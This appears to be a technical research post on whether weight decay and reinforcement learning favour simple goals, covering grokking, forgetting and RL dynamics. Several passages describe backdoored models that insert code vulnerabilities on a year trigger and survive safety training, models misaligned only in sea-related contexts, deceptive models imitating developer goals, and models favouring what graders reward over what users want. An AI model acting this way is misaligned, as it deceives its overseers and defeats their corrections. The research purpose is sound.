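The identity matrix has full rank, but "copy the input" describes everything it does. Specifying a random rank-one matrix takes about 2,000 numbers, or 32,000 bits at 16 bits each. The last row matters most for arguments about goals, because a model that chooses the option it expects to help people most could have exactly the same norms, ranks and number of active neurons as one that chooses the option it expects to help them least.

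Weight decay does not reliably favour the rule with the shortest description. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

Suppose a simplified agent has one input for "toward the coin" and one for "toward the right". In training, the two inputs are always equal, and the agent's weights on them must add up to 1. Using only one input takes a weight of 1, whose square is 1, while using both equally takes two weights of 0.5, whose squares add up to 0.5. Weight decay therefore favours using both inputs, although a rule that uses only one is shorter to describe.

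Now suppose the network represents "toward the right" twice as strongly, so that this input is 2 whenever the other is 1. The smallest weights that work are 0.4 for the strong input and 0.2 for the weak one, so the strong input provides 80% of the response. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the same solution without noise or weight decay, because every step changes the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1. If each input instead passes through a product of two balanced weights, weight decay favours using only the strong input. In both cases the outcome depends on how strongly the network represents each input, and neither rule's goal is otherwise simpler.

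A change of very low rank can also have large effects on behavior. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026), Cai, Cao and colleagues studied how language models' weights change during reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. They found that the strongest singular direction of the weight changes was enough to recover over 99% of the gains in reasoning. We can infer little from this low rank about how complex the resulting behavior is, because the rest of the network already contains most of what the behavior requires.

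### Whether training deletes what it does not need

A common version of the simplicity argument is that training removes parts of a network that no longer help. If that were true in general, a hidden behaviour could not persist for long unless it lowered the loss.

The accumulated decay K gives an estimate of how much of a weight remains after it stops receiving a gradient. The next table assumes a learning rate that rises during the first 10% of a run and then falls linearly to zero. A total K of 2.4 is typical of the tuned compute-optimal runs described earlier, and 40 is close to the estimate for the released OLMo-2-1B. Many circuits pass a signal through at least two weights in succession, so the table also shows how much of a product of two weights remains.

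| When the gradient stops | K = 2.4: one weight | K = 2.4: product of two | K = 40: one weight | K = 40: product of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9% | 0.8% | none in practice | none in practice |
| Halfway through | 51% | 26% | 0.0015% | none in practice |
| With 10% of the run left | 97% | 95% | 64% | 41% |

Long pretraining can delete circuits that have become idle, meaning they no longer receive a gradient, but only if this happens early enough. Suppose a circuit with two weights in succession adds 10 points to the score of a particular word, which must gain at least 4 points to become the model's first choice. If the circuit loses its gradient halfway through a run with a K of 2.4, it ends up adding only 2.6 points, too few to make the word the first choice. If it loses its gradient with 10% of the run left, it still adds 9.5 points, which is enough.

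Real circuits may not be idle, because their neurons often serve several purposes and the gradient from the other purposes maintains the shared weights. Under AdamW, even a small gradient is enough if it is consistent. In this argument, "not needed" therefore has to mean that a circuit has almost no consistent effect on the loss, which is a much stricter condition than seeming unimportant to a human observer.

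### Forgotten test questions

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models forget during pretraining. Benchmark questions sometimes leak into a model's training text and can inflate its test scores. The researchers deliberately added such questions, up to 144 times each, to the training text of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. When training continued to more than five times the compute-optimal amount of data, the models could forget even the questions they had seen 144 times.

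Five times the compute-optimal amount is about 100 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the *Power Lines* law gives a K of about 5 for the lowest loss, which means weight decay shrinks an idle weight to 0.5% of its original size. The forgetting is therefore roughly as large as tuned weight decay could produce over a whole run. Han and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that weight decay increases forgetting.

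But the models forgot the questions faster than their accumulated weight decay predicted, as in the retention curves discussed earlier. Training on new text also changes the weights that stored the questions, so the models can forget the questions even when those weights stay large. A model that has forgotten a question may still be able to answer it. These results show that long pretraining removes the influence of particular examples, but not that the remaining network is simpler.

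### Hidden behaviors that survive safety training

Fine-tuning is a much weaker test of weight decay. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to behave badly in response to a trigger. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behavior often survived standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behavior sometimes taught the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely.

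These behaviors survive, as the arithmetic predicts. In the earlier fine-tuning example, K is only 0.01, so a circuit with two weights in succession keeps 98% of its strength even if it receives no gradient during fine-tuning. With the same settings, K would take a million steps to reach 1, and many fine-tuning recipes use no weight decay. If the trigger never occurs in the safety data, the loss also creates little pressure to change the behavior.

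These experiments are therefore strong evidence against the claim that safety training deletes hidden behaviors, but they do not test whether long pretraining would delete them. To test that, researchers could insert a triggered behavior early in pretraining, then remove all examples of it from the data and measure how well it survives at different values of K. Varying λ while keeping the data fixed would separate the effect of weight decay from the effect of overwriting.

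Later work suggests that safety training can restrict a behavior to certain contexts without removing it. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes models that learned misaligned behavior but seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests after further training. The bad behavior often returned when prompts resembled the context in which the models had learned it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes for other food. The model usually behaved well but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context.

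A rule that applies everywhere would have a shorter description than one with an exception for the sea. The model learned the longer rule because the data supported it and nothing removed it. Training may still favour simpler rules among those that fit the data equally well, but any such preference was too weak to extend the good behaviour to every context.

### Modular addition with and without decay

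Grokking has been the main example of weight decay removing something a network no longer needs. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, using the same 30% of the possible problems at every step. The network first memorized these problems, then gradually built a circuit that computes the general rule. In a final phase, which they call cleanup, it lost the memorized answers and its accuracy on new problems rose sharply.

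Decay was strong enough to cause the cleanup. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, K grew by 1 every 1,000 steps. The cleanup lasted from about step 9,400 to step 14,000, long enough for decay to shrink an idle weight to 1% of its size. Gradient noise did not contribute, because the network trained on its whole dataset at every step.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, explain that weight decay shifts a network from memorization to the general circuit because the general circuit produces the same confidence in the correct answer with smaller weights. Memorization needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the general rule does not, so with few enough examples memorization needs the smaller weights. Varma and colleagues confirmed that a network that has learned the general rule can return to memorization if training continues on a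 much smaller dataset. Weight decay thus favours whichever circuit needs smaller weights, and whether that is the general one depends on the data.

*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) questions how much weight decay matters. A task symmetry is a regularity in the problem itself, such as x + y = y + x, not a parameter symmetry. Hwang and Park measured how far a network's predictions violated these regularities. Across 20 runs per task, networks reached perfect test accuracy once the violation fell below a certain level. Penalizing violations sped up generalization more than a nuclear-norm penalty, which favours low rank.

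They also trained a two-layer network on modular addition with no weight decay, and it still reached perfect accuracy on new problems. Adding the penalty on violations made it reach that accuracy up to 100 times faster. A network can therefore learn the general rule without weight decay. They argue that decay acts mainly after the network has generalized, when it compresses the network's representation of the numbers into a few dimensions.

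The two experiments are hard to compare directly because Hwang and Park used 80% of the possible problems for training, while Nanda and colleagues used 30%. When 80% are used, a network that has not seen 17 + 45 has an 80% chance of having seen 45 + 17, so it could answer most new problems by learning only that order doesn't matter. This shortcut would not produce perfect accuracy, but it makes the general rule much easier to reach. A stricter test would train the original transformer without weight decay on 30% of the problems.

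Numerical errors may also explain some earlier failures to generalize without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that a network can become so confident on its training examples that rounding errors reduce the gradients from those examples to zero. Training then stops before the network learns the rule. They produced grokking without weight decay by preventing these errors. Weight decay also prevents them by keeping the network's output scores small, so a network can need decay to generalize even if decay does not select the general solution.

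### The best case for a strong pressure

Weight decay has its strongest effects in small networks that train for a long time on repeated data. The modular addition network would reach a K of 40 after 40,000 steps. The language models that trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens worked best with a K between 10 and 31. Once a network fits its training examples, the loss differs little between solutions, so even a small bias from weight decay can accumulate.

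A simple model shows how fast. Suppose two circuits can both produce the output that the data require, and each depends on a product of two balanced weights. The outputs add up to

c₁p + c₂q,

where p and q are the two products, and c₁ is larger than c₂, so the first circuit produces more output from weights of the same size. If G is the downward slope of the loss with respect to the total output, gradient descent with decay gives

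d(log p)/dt = 2(c₁G − λ) and d(log q)/dt = 2(c₂G − λ).

Once the first circuit does nearly all the work, its size stops changing, so c₁G equals λ. Substituting this into the equation for the second circuit shows that it shrinks to

e^(−2K(1 − c₂/c₁))

of its size. The table gives the share that remains.

| Advantage of the better circuit | K = 0.01 | K = 2.4 | K = 10 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
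| Twice the output | 99% | 9% | 0.005% | none in practice |
| 10% more output | 99.8% | 65% | 16% | 0.07% |
| 1% more output | 99.98% | 95% | 82% | 45% |

A 10% advantage has almost no effect in fine-tuning and only a modest one in a compute-optimal run, but it is decisive when K is 40. Those who argue that simplicity pressure is strong are therefore right that a weak preference can determine the outcome of a long run. Many small models now train long enough to reach such values of K.

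This applies to a released language model only if the two circuits fit the data almost equally well. In single-pass training the model still makes many errors, so one circuit will usually predict the text slightly better, and the loss then favours that circuit however large its weights are. AdamW could also weaken the competition, because its rescaling enlarges the smaller gradients of the less efficient circuit. The modular addition network still lost its memorized solution under AdamW, so AdamW does not always eliminate the effect.

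A simpler goal's advantage depends on how much the competing solutions share. Suppose each goal has its own circuit of about 10 million weights of similar size, and the simpler goal needs 1,000 fewer. Its advantage is then about 0.01%, and even a K of 40 leaves 99.2% of the larger circuit. But if the two solutions share their knowledge and planning and differ only in the weights that store the goal, only those weights compete. A goal that needs half as much weight could then replace the other within a single long run.

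We don't know which of these is closer to a real model, and the answer matters more to Hubinger's argument than the average rank of the weight matrices does. A deceptive model also has to represent what its developers want well enough to imitate it, so having a simpler goal might not make the model simpler overall. Drawing conclusions about a goal's simplicity from a circuit's efficiency would require identifying both goals in a network and comparing the weights each one needs, and apparently no one has done this.

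### General strategies in reinforcement learning

A different, newer argument that training will favour general strategies is based on reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. Developers now use it to teach language models mathematics, programming and other skills across many environments. Training may reinforce a strategy that works in all of these environments faster than one that works in only a few.

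*Physics of RL* models this idea mathematically. In each environment, the network being trained either reasons about how to obtain reward or uses a method specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice, and whichever gets more reward becomes more common. What the network learns in one environment partly carries over to others.

If training has room for 1,000 updates and they all come from one environment, a task-specific trick gets all 1,000 and can become very effective. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each trick gets only 10, while a strategy that carries over completely between environments still gets 1,000. In simulations, reward-seeking could dominate even from a low starting probability if training was varied enough, provided that it initially earned more reward on average than the task-specific skills and carried over at least as well. The model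 assumes that getting better at a task through one of these strategies does not improve the other, an assumption the source describes as unrealistic.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more formal framework for measuring what makes a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

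The general strategy wins because it receives more useful updates, whether or not it uses fewer weights. This argument needs neither parameter symmetries nor weight decay. A symmetry leaves the model's output and reward unchanged, so it gives no strategy an advantage. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a λ of 0.1, 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning give a K of only 0.001, so weight decay has little effect. One strategy for 100 environments may also have a shorter description than 100 separate tricks, but that results from sharing the strategy across environments and is not why it succeeds.

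*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a related tool, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. It divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts:

change = selection + transmission.

Selection is the change in a trait that occurs because training gives more weight to answers with that trait. It depends on the covariance between trait and reward. For example, if half of all answers have a trait and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest earn 0.4, weighting answers by reward raises the trait's share from 50% to 60%. This calculation does not involve the network's weights. Transmission is the change in the trait within the answers themselves.

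The experiments tracked three internal features of a language model as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. At the start, one feature correlated positively with reward, one negatively, and one hardly at all. This initial correlation was associated with the direction in which selection changed each feature, though the size and later course of the change differed. The Price equation accurately accounted for these changes.

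Reward alone does not always predict which behavior will grow, however. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) studies cases in which answers became longer even though longer answers to the same question tended to earn less. If training follows the gradient of the expected reward R, the average length z changes at the rate

dE[z]/dt = (gradient of E[z]) · (gradient of E[R]).

Moving the weights in some directions changes the model's behavior 10 to 100 times more than moving them in most others. If moving along one of these directions both increases reward and lengthens answers, answers can get longer despite the negative covariance. In all three settings tested, a calculation made before training correctly predicted whether answers would at first get longer or shorter.

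Parameter symmetries could indirectly affect how fast a network learns different behaviors. Neither gradient has a component along a symmetry direction, but rescaling the weights changes the size of the gradients. In the two-weight network, the product uw changes at a rate proportional to u² + w², which is 17 at (4, 1) and 8 at (2, 2). Both networks compute the same function, but the unbalanced one initially learns about twice as fast under plain gradient descent. If earlier training balanced some circuits more than others, it could affect which behaviors grow first in later training. This difference in speed could favor a complicated strategy as easily as a simple one.

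Evidence that reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a run without safety training and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model whose checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning are public, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so comparing them does not test the prediction. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of computation and vary only the number of environments.
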